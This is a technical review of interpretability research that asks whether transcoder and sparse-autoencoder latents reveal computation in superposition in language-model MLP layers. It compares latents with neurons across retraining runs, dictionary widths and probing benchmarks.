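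Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer. Both matched the layer in width (8,192) and number of active units (8). For each neuron, they found the latent whose output direction was most similar to the neuron's, then averaged these similarities over all neurons.

| | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity to the nearest latent's decoder | 0.709 | 0.465 |
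| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.010 | 0.038 |

The transcoder did better than the SAE, even though the test seems to favour the SAE. The SAE receives the output it has to decompose, and that output is the kind of sparse sum that SAEs assume. The transcoder's lead also doesn't depend on its having the same form as the layer, since it persisted with 4 or 16 active latents and with two other sparsity rules, each over three seeds. With 4 active latents, for example, the similarities were 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE.

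In absolute terms, though, a mean cosine similarity of 0.709 is modest, equivalent to an angle of about 45 degrees. The nearest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24, so the transcoder learned a lot about the neurons but didn't recover them. It could have matched the layer exactly, since the two have the same architecture, and its prediction error was only 1%. An average can combine near-perfect matches with complete misses, and the frequent neurons may have been recovered better than the average because rare neurons contribute little to the error. Still, low error did not guarantee the right units, even under these favourable conditions.

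The experiment can't show what surplus latents do, because the dictionary was only as wide as the layer. A transcoder with 65,536 latents on the same layer would have eight per neuron, and we would know that at most 8,192 of them correspond to separate functions.

Korznikov and colleagues also compressed the sparse layer by training an ordinary dense MLP to reproduce its outputs. The dense MLP had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse layer, and reached a normalised error of 0.078. The researchers recorded which dense neurons were active whenever a given sparse neuron was. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity for each sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of it for each dense neuron. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, whose roles included predicting body parts and predicting expressions of time.

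We would expect this if the dense layer computes many of the sparse layer's functions by sharing neurons. But the measurements show which neurons are active together, not how many of the 8,192 functions the dense layer still computes. It may drop rare functions, or merge several into one, and still have an error of 0.078.

### Narrow copies of a Gemma layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar compression on a real layer. They trained gated MLPs to reproduce the outputs of an MLP layer in the middle of Gemma 3 4B. The widest copy had as many neurons as the original, and each of the others had half as many as the one before. They counted an original neuron as matched if some neuron in the copy had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with it on both the input and output sides. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

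| Neurons in the copy | Original neurons with a match | Share of the original | Matches per neuron of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | about 7,430 | 72.6% | 0.73 |
| 5,120 | about 2,890 | 28.2% | 0.56 |
| 2,560 | about 645 | 6.3% | 0.25 |
| 1,280 | about 92 | 0.9% | 0.07 |

Over these three halvings, the number of matches fell by a factor of about 80, while the FVU rose by a factor of less than 7, from 0.023 to 0.152. The narrowest copy reproduces 85% of the output's variance, although almost none of its neurons resemble the originals. If the narrow copies had kept the most active neurons and dropped the rest, the last column would have stayed near 0.73. The neurons that do have a match tend to be the most active ones, and this tendency is strongest in the narrowest copy.

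Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the narrow copies may be starting to use superposition. To test this, they took the tokens on which an original neuron was among the 32 most active and measured how much the copy's output still stood out along that neuron's output direction. They counted the neuron as represented if the copy kept at least 70% of the original contrast. In the copy with 2,560 neurons, about 7% of the original neurons were represented but had no match in the weights, while 9% were represented and had a match, using a looser standard for a match than in the table.

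One unmatched neuron responds to the opening bracket of an aside. Its closest counterpart in the copy responds to brackets before citations, but pushes the output in the wrong direction. Neurons for dashes, commas and digits produce most of the contrast. The dash neuron alone is enough to produce the contrast, because 87% of the tokens that activate the dash neuron most strongly also activate the original bracket neuron. The dash neuron also pushes the output towards the directions of several other original neurons.

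In this example, the copy shares a neuron, but it isn't clear that it computes the original function. The dash neuron responds to something that often occurs with what the bracket neuron detects, and its output happens to point partly the right way. By contrast, each of the 100 functions in the 50-neuron network has its own recognisable code. The other evidence is weak too. A regression on the copy's neurons explained 62% of the variance in the activations of represented but unmatched neurons, and 53% for neurons that were neither represented nor matched. A copy can therefore predict much of an original neuron's activity without computing its function.

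The widest copy could have reproduced the layer exactly by copying every neuron, but more than a quarter of the original neurons have no match in it, even though its FVU is only 0.023. Since a network with the same architecture and width can miss neurons, a transcoder's failure to find them is weak evidence that they are unimportant. Similarly, a unit of the replacement that matches no neuron may have its direction because of incomplete training, not because it computes a function hidden among several neurons.

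### The missing control

No published study appears to have trained a wide transcoder on a network known to compute in superposition. All the transcoders in this section were trained on layers where every neuron has its own function, and nobody has reported a transcoder for the dense copies of Korznikov and colleagues or the narrow copies of Shabalin and Piotrowski. The argument from width therefore lacks a control. We know that transcoders can produce surplus latents when a layer does not compute in superposition, but not what they produce when it does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test interpretability methods on their 50-neuron network.

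This experiment would take little compute. One could train transcoders with 50, 100, 200 and 800 latents on that network and on the version trained with squared error, which has the same architecture but computes only 50 of the functions. If the number of live latents reflects the number of functions, it should level off near 100 for the first network and near 50 for the second as the dictionary widens. If it keeps growing in both, then the 175,000 live latents for Gemma 3 4B are weak evidence of how many functions that layer computes. A third network should have 50 neurons that only pass on 25 numbers, in which earlier layers have stored 100 sparse features. Its transcoder might also have 100 live latents, and the experiment should check whether anything distinguishes them from the latents for the network that computes 100 ReLUs.

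The count might exceed 100 even where the layer computes in superposition. Suppose two features share a neuron, and one input is 1 while the other is −1. Their contributions cancel at the shared neuron, so the output for the active feature loses nearly a fifth of its value. A transcoder has to reproduce the layer's output, including this error, and a wide one could use separate latents for pairs of features that interfere. Up to about 2,700 pairs share a neuron in this network. Latents for such pairs would describe how the layer behaves, but they would not be additional functions that the layer learned in training.

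The dense copy of the sparse language model would allow a more realistic experiment. One could train a transcoder with 8,192 or more latents on the copy's 1,024 neurons and compare the latents with the 8,192 neurons of the original sparse layer. One would first have to establish which of those neurons' functions the copy still computes, for example by giving it inputs that activate one sparse neuron at a time and comparing its output with the original's.

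## Wider dictionaries, retraining and random networks

Researchers can learn something without a control network by training different transcoders on the same layer. If the number of live latents measures what the layer computes, it should level off as the dictionary gets wider, and a second training run should find the same latents as the first. In experiments so far, most latents of a wide transcoder do not reappear in a second run, and whether the number of live latents levels off depends on the training method.

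### Splitting and absorption

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a case of feature splitting from Bricken and colleagues. One SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Splitting can go much further. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, jacobcd52 trained dictionaries on the six-layer model Pythia-70M with a penalty on the number of earlier latents that each latent depends on. Despite the penalty, one latent that responded to capitalised words after "of" depended on 169 earlier latents, most of which seemed to respond to "of" in different contexts. The method didn't find the single direction for "of" that the computation needed.

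Absorption can narrow what a broad latent covers. In the earlier example, a latent for words that start with L does not activate on "lion". If the "lion" latent also writes the direction for the initial L, one latent is active instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty, as it did for French legal text. The same can happen with "lemon", "London" and every other common word that has its own latent, so in a wide dictionary the broad latent may cover only the L words that are too rare to have one.

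Unlike splitting, absorption doesn't necessarily add latents, but it gives latents boundaries that the layer doesn't have. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neither splitting nor absorption appeared in their transcoders unless they changed the training procedure, so it is unclear how common either is in transcoders generally.

### Quantities that vary smoothly

A wider transcoder can keep dividing a smoothly varying quantity into finer pieces, whereas a category like base64 has a limited number of subcategories. For example, suppose the MLP layer's output represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. A transcoder has m latents for it, spaced evenly around the circle, and only the latent closest to the point is active. That latent can write only along its own direction, so if the point lies at an angle φ from this direction, the squared error is sin²φ, which averages about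 3.3/m² over the circle. The error is 2.3% of the variance with 12 latents and 0.6% with 24. Each further doubling cuts it to a quarter, but it never reaches zero, so adding a latent always reduces it a little.

The number of latents on the circle depends on what other features the dictionary could use them for. Suppose a separate feature of the same size is present on one token in 10,000. A latent for it would reduce the average squared error by about 0.0001. The 40th latent on the circle reduces the error by about the same amount, so the dictionary with the lowest error has about 40 latents on the circle before it covers the rare feature. A dictionary wide enough to cover features that occur on one token in a million would have almost 190 latents on the circle, even though the layer might produce the whole circle with a few neurons.

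The sparsity setting matters too. If two latents can be active at once, four latents can reproduce the circle exactly, with one for each direction along two axes.

A real example is the number of characters since the last line break, which a model needs to predict the next one. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and recorded where in the line each unit of Gemma 3 4B responded most. In layer 21, two latents of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder had encoder vectors close to the input direction of the same neuron, and their response curves were slightly shifted copies of that neuron's. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that many latents that change from one training run to the next could be tiles on such a curve or surface, but did not test this.

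### What wider SAEs add

Leask and colleagues developed a way to sort the latents of a wide SAE into those that carry new information and those that repeat information a narrower SAE already captures. They trained eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and added latents from each SAE to the next smaller SAE, one at a time.

Adding a latent from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error if the latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE. Adding other latents tended to increase the error, because the smaller SAE already represented their information and the sum then included it twice. The larger SAE had 657 latents below the 0.7 threshold. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose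 by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

So at these widths, most of the 768 additional latents seem to represent something new. However, both SAEs are narrower than GPT-2's MLP layers, which have 3,072 neurons. Later doublings reduced the error less. The first reduced it by 18%, and the last, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, by 6%.

Some latents in the wider SAEs were similar to several latents in a narrower one, which suggested that they were combinations, like the "red square" latent. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and expressed each decoder vector as a sum of about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposed into directions for scientists, famous people, German things, space, electricity and words that start with E. When GPT-4o-mini was given explanations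 of a latent's components, it picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a complete list of indivisible features. In a transcoder, though, a latent whose decoder vector decomposes is not necessarily spurious. An MLP layer that recalls facts might detect the name "Einstein" in one step and write "scientist", "German" and "famous" together. Its output would be a sum of common directions, but the detector would still be a single function. Distinguishing this case from a "red square" latent requires testing the input side, for example with the interaction test.

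### Addition as a lookup table

A transcoder can use far too many latents to represent a computation that the layer really performs. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders that broke addition into highly specific latents, such as one for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", which covers sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9. The paper cites other work suggesting that models instead store numbers in a geometric arrangement, in which simple transformations perform arithmetic.

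Here is how that could work for last digits. Place the ten digits round a circle, 36 degrees apart, so that 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. To add two digits, add their angles. The result is 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which is the digit 5. If A and B are the two angles, the coordinates of the sum are

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

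Adding two last digits takes four products. A gated neuron with a ReLU gate computes ReLU(g) · u, and a second one with both signs reversed computes −ReLU(−g) · u, so their sum is exactly g · u. Eight gated neurons can therefore add any two last digits. A transcoder with only one latent active at a time needs a latent for each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, or 12.5 latents per neuron.

Each of these latents would pass the interaction test, because no sum of the two digits' separate effects reproduces the layer's output. But the layer computes two functions, the two coordinates of the sum, and no neuron computes in superposition.

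Lindsey and colleagues propose a replacement that can represent such a layer more economically. It is a mixture of linear transforms, each of which is active on only some tokens:

y ≈ Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) · U_t V_t x

Like a latent's activation, the factor φ(e_t · x − b_t) determines whether transform t is active and how strongly. Where a latent would write a fixed vector, a transform applies a matrix to the input. V_t reduces x to a few numbers, as many as the transform's rank, and U_t turns them into an output vector. In the example, ten transforms of rank 2 would be enough, one for each value of the first digit. The transform for 6 rotates the position of the second digit by 216 degrees, whatever that digit is.

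On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues compared transcoders and mixtures with the same number of parameters. They repeatedly quadrupled the training computation by doubling both the size of the replacement and the number of training steps. At a given L0, the mixtures had much lower error, and the smallest mixture did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. The transcoders' error seemed to level off near the largest size, about 10 million latents, although Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning could be the cause.

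Their best mixture had transforms of ranks between 32 and 512. A transcoder with 262,144 latents has as many parameters as only about 3,150 transforms in the same proportions, so the number of units in an accurate replacement depends heavily on the form of the unit. One transform can act on hundreds of input directions, so the number of transforms is not a count of the layer's functions either. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage over transcoders for its Mixture of Decoders, which uses full-rank transforms with shared parameters, on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

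Lindsey and colleagues also compared Jacobians, on the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues had used. The mixtures matched the layer's Jacobian better than transcoders with the same L0, and the transcoders' match got worse as they got wider. Part of the gap arises because L0 limits the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, but that limit doesn't change with width, so it doesn't explain the decline. Splitting could explain it. So could computation in superposition, because Olah's argument implies that a transcoder with exactly one latent per function would also match the Jacobian poorly. Lindsey and colleagues call all these results preliminary.

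### Training the same dictionary twice

Retraining tests whether a dictionary's latents depend on its random initialisation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

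Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Longer training raised the overlap, while more latents or more active latents per token lowered it. Absorption usually increases when fewer latents are active, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main cause of the mismatch. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

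Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the experiment with transcoders. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders with 64 active latents per token on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, where a public transcoder has 175,000 live latents. They counted a latent as matched if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other run. Chance matches are practically impossible at this threshold, since the closest of 262,144 random directions to a given direction in 2,560 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.1.

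| Latents | Live latents | Matched in the other run | Matched, as a share of live latents | Matched, as a share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% |
| 65,536 | 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 131,072 | 130,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% |
| 262,144 | 259,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% |
| 1,048,576 | 895,000 | 22,000 | 2.5% | 14% |

The widest transcoder has 28 times as many live latents as the narrowest, but little more than twice as many matched latents. The layer has 20,480 signed neurons, so even the widest transcoder has only about one matched latent per signed neuron. About half of its matched latents are close copies of single neurons, and the share is larger at smaller widths. The recurring latents therefore provide little evidence that the layer computes more functions than it has signed neurons.

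### Starting values and training methods

Many latents in these transcoders barely moved during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the random starting weights of a transcoder with 262,144 latents to its weights after 15,000 steps. Among latents that do not copy a neuron, the median cosine similarity between the initial and final encoder vectors was 0.48, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions, and many were above 0.8. A latent that ends close to its random starting point will differ from seed to seed.

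They then started each encoder vector at a neuron's input direction, with a little noise added. After training, 92% of the latents still had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron's input direction, compared with 11% when the starting values were random. Both kinds of transcoder reached the same loss, but those that started from neurons reached it faster. Two equally accurate transcoders for the same layer can therefore have very different latents.

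The results also depend on the training method. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained additional transcoders with a second codebase, which uses smaller starting weights for wider dictionaries. The table shows how many latents were live on about 200,000 tokens and how many matched across seeds.

| Method | Live, of 262,144 | Live, of 1,048,576 | Matched, of 262,144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, first codebase | 259,000 | 895,000 | 20,400 |
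| TopK, second codebase | 83,000 | 111,000 | 28,000 |
| JumpReLU, second codebase | 202,000 | 262,000 | 67,000 |

For one layer and one width, the number of live latents varies by a factor of eight. The JumpReLU transcoders seem to level off at about 260,000 live latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect this is because the small starting weights and the sparsity penalty together push many latents to zero, so the plateau may not be the true number of features.

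The 67,000 matched JumpReLU latents are the strongest evidence here for computation in superposition. There are more than three per signed neuron, and only about 13,000 latents in that transcoder copy a neuron. In a JumpReLU run with the larger starting weights, most live latents had also turned well away from their initial directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the matched latents. There could well be as many at larger widths, since the overlap figures they report imply roughly 80,000 matched latents in the widest JumpReLU transcoder, if the number of latents that copy neurons stays the same.

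However, recurrence alone cannot show that the layer computed these features, because the latents for the twelve months could recur too. The 67,000 would also have to pass the other tests, such as the interaction test.

### Networks with random weights

Latents can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that a language model could still write plausible explanations for the latents.

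A likely reason lies in the text itself. Even a random network gives each token its own embedding, so the vectors for "lion" resemble each other wherever the word appears, and a latent can respond to "lion" alone. An explanation of that latent would score well even though the network was never trained. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens, so a dictionary with one latent per token would have about 16 latents for every neuron in an MLP layer.

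This weakens the argument from the blind ratings of the Pythia-410M transcoder, where 82% of the sampled latents were interpretable. Some of those latents would probably be interpretable in an untrained copy of the model too. Trained and random networks still differ in other respects, since Farnik and colleagues found sparser derivatives in trained models than in random ones.

For the question of width, an informative control would be to train transcoders of different widths on an MLP layer with random weights. If they had as many live latents per neuron as transcoders for a trained layer, the count would mainly reflect the variety of the text. The number of matched latents would also be worth comparing. But even a difference between the random and trained layers would need careful interpretation, because many ANDs that no later layer uses can be read out linearly from a wide random layer.

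### Why a real feature might fail to recur

One reason is that some features occur on very few tokens, which gives the dictionary little to learn from, so a run may or may not find them. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents shared by all nine SAEs tended to be among the most frequent. Some unmatched latents had good explanations, so a single run evidently misses some recognisable patterns. For example, one unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87.

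A method that ecologists use to count fish can help check whether rare features explain the unmatched latents. If two independent catches of n fish have s fish in common, the lake holds about n²/s. Suppose every live latent in the TopK transcoders is a real feature and each run finds a random selection. The narrowest pair then implies about 110,000 features in the layer, and the widest implies about 36 million. A fixed number of equally findable features would give similar estimates at every width. Differences in feature frequency could explain the rise, because wider dictionaries reach rarer features. But by the formula for Adler and Shavit's lower bound, with its constants set to 1, 36 million functions would need about 30,000 neurons, three times as many as the layer has. Rare features may account for some of the unmatched latents, but are unlikely to account for nearly all.

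A split latent may also follow a distinction that matters to the model. jacobcd52 relays Lucius Bushnaq's argument that a network may use a broad direction such as "animal" in some contexts and specific ones such as "elephant" in others. A dictionary with latents for both would represent the same information twice, so training tends to leave one out. If the broad latent is left out, the specific latents would still be real features, and the count would miss the broad feature.

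The decoder vectors give a first indication of whether a split reflects the layer or only the dictionary. If the latents for letters and digits in base64 write in the same direction, the layer's output has the same direction for both, and the split comes from the dictionary. If they write in different directions, the output does differ, but the layer might only be passing on a difference already in its input, since letters and digits are different tokens.

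Two training runs may also find the same region of the output space but divide it differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. Comparing only decoder vectors, they found that a latent reappeared on average in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents were either stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, or unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

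The unstable latents together occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, about 60% of the space compared with 80%, and the subspace from one run fitted the unstable latents of other runs well. In a synthetic dataset with known features confined to a few dimensions, SAEs also recovered the subspace but not the individual features. An unmatched latent can therefore be a mixture of real features, so a low match rate does not prove that a dictionary has found nothing.

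Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, however. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a direction in one random 460-dimensional subspace would on average have 60% of its squared length in another. Removing unstable latents also worsened the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency. A perfectly reproducible subspace could still contain either 460 orthogonal features or thousands in superposition. Counting the latents a dictionary places there wouldn't show which, because the number depends on the dictionary's width.

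## Comparing latents with the layer's own neurons

When researchers train the same TopK transcoder twice, at least about half of the latents that appear both times are close copies of single neurons. Researchers adopted transcoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. The inference from a transcoder's width to computation in superposition rests on a similar assumption, that latents are the layer's functions and neurons are parts those functions share. If neurons are good units by themselves, and the latents that matter are mostly copies of them, the layer may compute only about as many functions as it has neurons.

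### An MLP layer as a narrow transcoder

To compare neurons with latents, one has to give each neuron a single input direction and make it zero on most tokens. Splitting a gated neuron by sign supplies the direction, W_up + W_gate or W_up − W_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski justify this choice with the gradient of the neuron's activation, which for large positive g is close to

u W_gate + g W_up

Suppose W_gate and W_up are perpendicular and have length 1. The gradient points along W_up + W_gate when g and u are both 3, and along W_up − W_gate when g is 3 and u is −3. These directions are only approximate when g and u differ in magnitude. With g = 6 and u = 1, the gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with W_up + W_gate. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activations roughly agreed with the prediction.

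The other step is to make the neurons sparse by keeping the k neurons with the largest absolute activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski use k between 32 and 128. The layer is now a transcoder with 20,480 latents, whose encoder vectors are W_up ± W_gate and whose decoder vectors are ±W_down. It needs no training and is narrower than a dictionary of 262,144 latents.

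### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on some task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the others to their average activation. A circuit has a faithfulness of 1 if the model still prefers the correct verb as strongly as before, and 0 if it does no better than with every unit set to its average.

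About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, and SAEs needed about as many latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the coordinates of the MLP output as the "neurons". Those coordinates are sums over all the neurons, and no nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, so there is little reason for a feature to line up with one. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. A better method for estimating effects closed the remaining gap to the SAEs.

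Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which researchers at Anthropic had earlier traced with cross-layer transcoders. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups that matched the steps found with the transcoders, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name another state's capital. One neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried.

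Neurons can therefore be useful units for explaining a particular behaviour even if each one has several functions. In the 50-neuron network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, each of the 100 functions uses five to seven neurons, so a circuit for one function would be just as small, although every neuron in it also serves about ten others. We would still expect superposition to make neuron circuits several times larger than circuits made of the true functions. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues were no larger than the SAE circuits, but this is weak evidence against superposition, because the SAEs had only 2.3 latents per neuron and may not have found the true functions. Arora and colleagues did not compare neurons with transcoders on this benchmark.

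### Neurons scored as dictionary units

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) scores neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests made for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The results below are for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The layer has 9,216 neurons, and the SAE and the transcoder have 16,384 latents each. The explanation score measures how well a language model's description of a unit (a neuron or latent) predicts when the unit is active. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a few units to detect a concept.

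| Units | Explanation score | Probing score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | 0.854 | 64% |
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.846 | 70% |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 100% |
| The 10 most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 16% |
| Neurons of a randomly initialised layer | 0.679 | 0.798 | 100% |

Keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token brings the neurons' explanation score close to the transcoder's, but these ten neurons explain only 16% of the variance of the layer's output. The scores have a narrow range, since even a random layer reaches 0.679 and 0.798, so a small difference between neurons and latents may matter more than it seems.

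One author also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where each came from, and found a clear pattern in 27 of the transcoder latents, 18 of the top-10 neurons, 15 of the SAE latents and 14 of the ordinary neurons. Most of the transcoder's lead came from latents that respond to surface patterns such as a particular word. All four kinds had similar numbers of units that respond to broader concepts, between 8 and 11.

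Ye and colleagues then compared the transcoder's decoder vectors with the neurons' output directions. Only 527 latents, or 3.2%, had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some neuron, and 66% were below 0.3 with every neuron. A direction that combines m perpendicular neuron directions equally has a similarity of 1/√m with each, so such a latent falls below 0.3 only if it combines at least twelve neurons. Counting signs separately, this transcoder has fewer latents than the layer has neurons, 16,384 against 18,432. Each latent could have matched a different neuron, but most did not. Latents that resemble no neuron can therefore appear even when latents don't outnumber neurons, so the 66% does not by itself show that the layer spreads functions over many neurons.

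The 66% is probably also too high. Ye and colleagues define the measure as the largest cosine similarity, not the largest in absolute value, so a latent that copies the negative side of a gated neuron would count as unlike that neuron. The measure also ignores the input directions. They conclude that the transcoder may have split the neurons' features into simpler ones or invented new ones, and that they can't tell which from their analysis.

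### Probing and interpretability on newer models

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran probes on 113 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment, toxicity or the language of a text. They ranked units by how much their average activation differed between the two classes and fitted a classifier to the highest-ranked ones. The table gives the average AUC for a single unit.

| Model | Latents per neuron | AUC, best neuron | AUC, best latent | Tasks the neuron won | Tasks the latent won |
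|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.6 | 0.877 | 0.849 | 70 | 18 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 16.9 | 0.864 | 0.819 | 79 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow transcoder | 2.3 | 0.883 | 0.843 | 79 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wide transcoder | 9.1 | 0.883 | 0.839 | 80 | 15 |

The neurons outperformed the latents on every model and dictionary pair tested, though by less when the classifier could use 16 units. The wider of the two Llama transcoders has four times as many latents as the narrower one but did no better, so on these tasks the additional latents were not better detectors of the concepts than the ones the narrower transcoder already had.

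These tasks involve broad, common concepts, though, and most of a surplus of 100,000 latents would have to represent rarer, narrower ones. Latents did better than neurons on two-word phrases, the only narrow concepts tested. A unit can also score well on a probe by detecting something that is only correlated with the concept, and Shabalin and Piotrowski accept that their neurons may sometimes do this.

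They also tested how easy the units are to tell apart. A language model saw ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and had to say which of the two units a further excerpt came from. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the tokens that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. So a neuron seems to have one clear meaning at its strongest activations and several at weaker ones. Superposition predicts this pattern. In the shared neuron that Elhage and colleagues traced, for example, the strongest activations come only from the feature with the larger input weight, while weaker ones can come from either feature.

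### Replacement and reconstruction

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons with weak activations set to zero make a worse replacement model than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski at first got the same result on Gemma 3 4B, where the pruned neurons had a high replacement KL and an FVU above 1.

They suspect the cause is a normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP layer, which gives the output roughly the same length whichever neurons one keeps. If the pruned output has the right length but points at an angle θ to the true output, the squared error is 2 − 2 cos θ times the squared length. This exceeds the squared length once θ is larger than 60 degrees, so a moderately wrong direction is enough to push the FVU to about 1.

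To correct the output, they multiplied it by a trained matrix:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

Here y is the output of the pruned neurons, and W_recon starts as the identity matrix. After training, the neurons had a lower replacement KL than the transcoders but still had a substantially higher FVU, and the same was true on the other models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions. This would matter for counting latents, because some of the surplus latents could be reconstructing output variance that no later layer uses.

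However, the comparison favors the neurons. The loss for W_recon included KL, while Shabalin and Piotrowski describe no such correction for the transcoders, which were trained only to reproduce the layer's output. KL also varies a lot between transcoders. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, their TopK transcoder with 64 active latents had a KL of 0.77 and an FVU of 0.166, while the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoder had a KL of 4.59 and an FVU of 0.156, on a slightly different target. Briefly fine-tuning the transcoders on KL would show how much of the neurons' lead is due to the correction.

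Attribution graphs trace the influence of units on a particular prediction. In these graphs, with 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders accounted for more of the influence than neurons did, but the TopK transcoders did not.

### Latents that copy a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder are both close to the directions of the same neuron. Their threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders they examined, the similarities form two separate clusters, one for neuron features and one for the remaining latents, so the exact threshold matters less.

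The table shows the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, each for the layer two thirds of the way through its model, with a threshold of 0.6. Each has 262,144 latents. The last column divides the number of neuron features by the number of neurons, counting the two signs separately.

| Model | Share of latents that are neuron features | Their share of all activations | Neuron features per signed neuron |
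|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 2.3 |

In the transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, about 30 of the 47 latents active on an average token are neuron features. The 23,000 neuron features each fire on about one token in 780, and the other 152,000 live latents on about one in 8,900. Most of the latents active on a typical token therefore add few functions to those of the neurons. But the transcoder has many more latents that are not neuron features, and these fire rarely, as we would expect of functions that a layer would put in superposition.

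The 27B model has about 97,000 neuron features but only 43,008 signed neurons, so at least 54,000 of these features must share a neuron and sign with another latent. These are clear candidates for feature splitting, although two latents that each have a similarity of 0.6 to the same neuron can differ considerably from each other.

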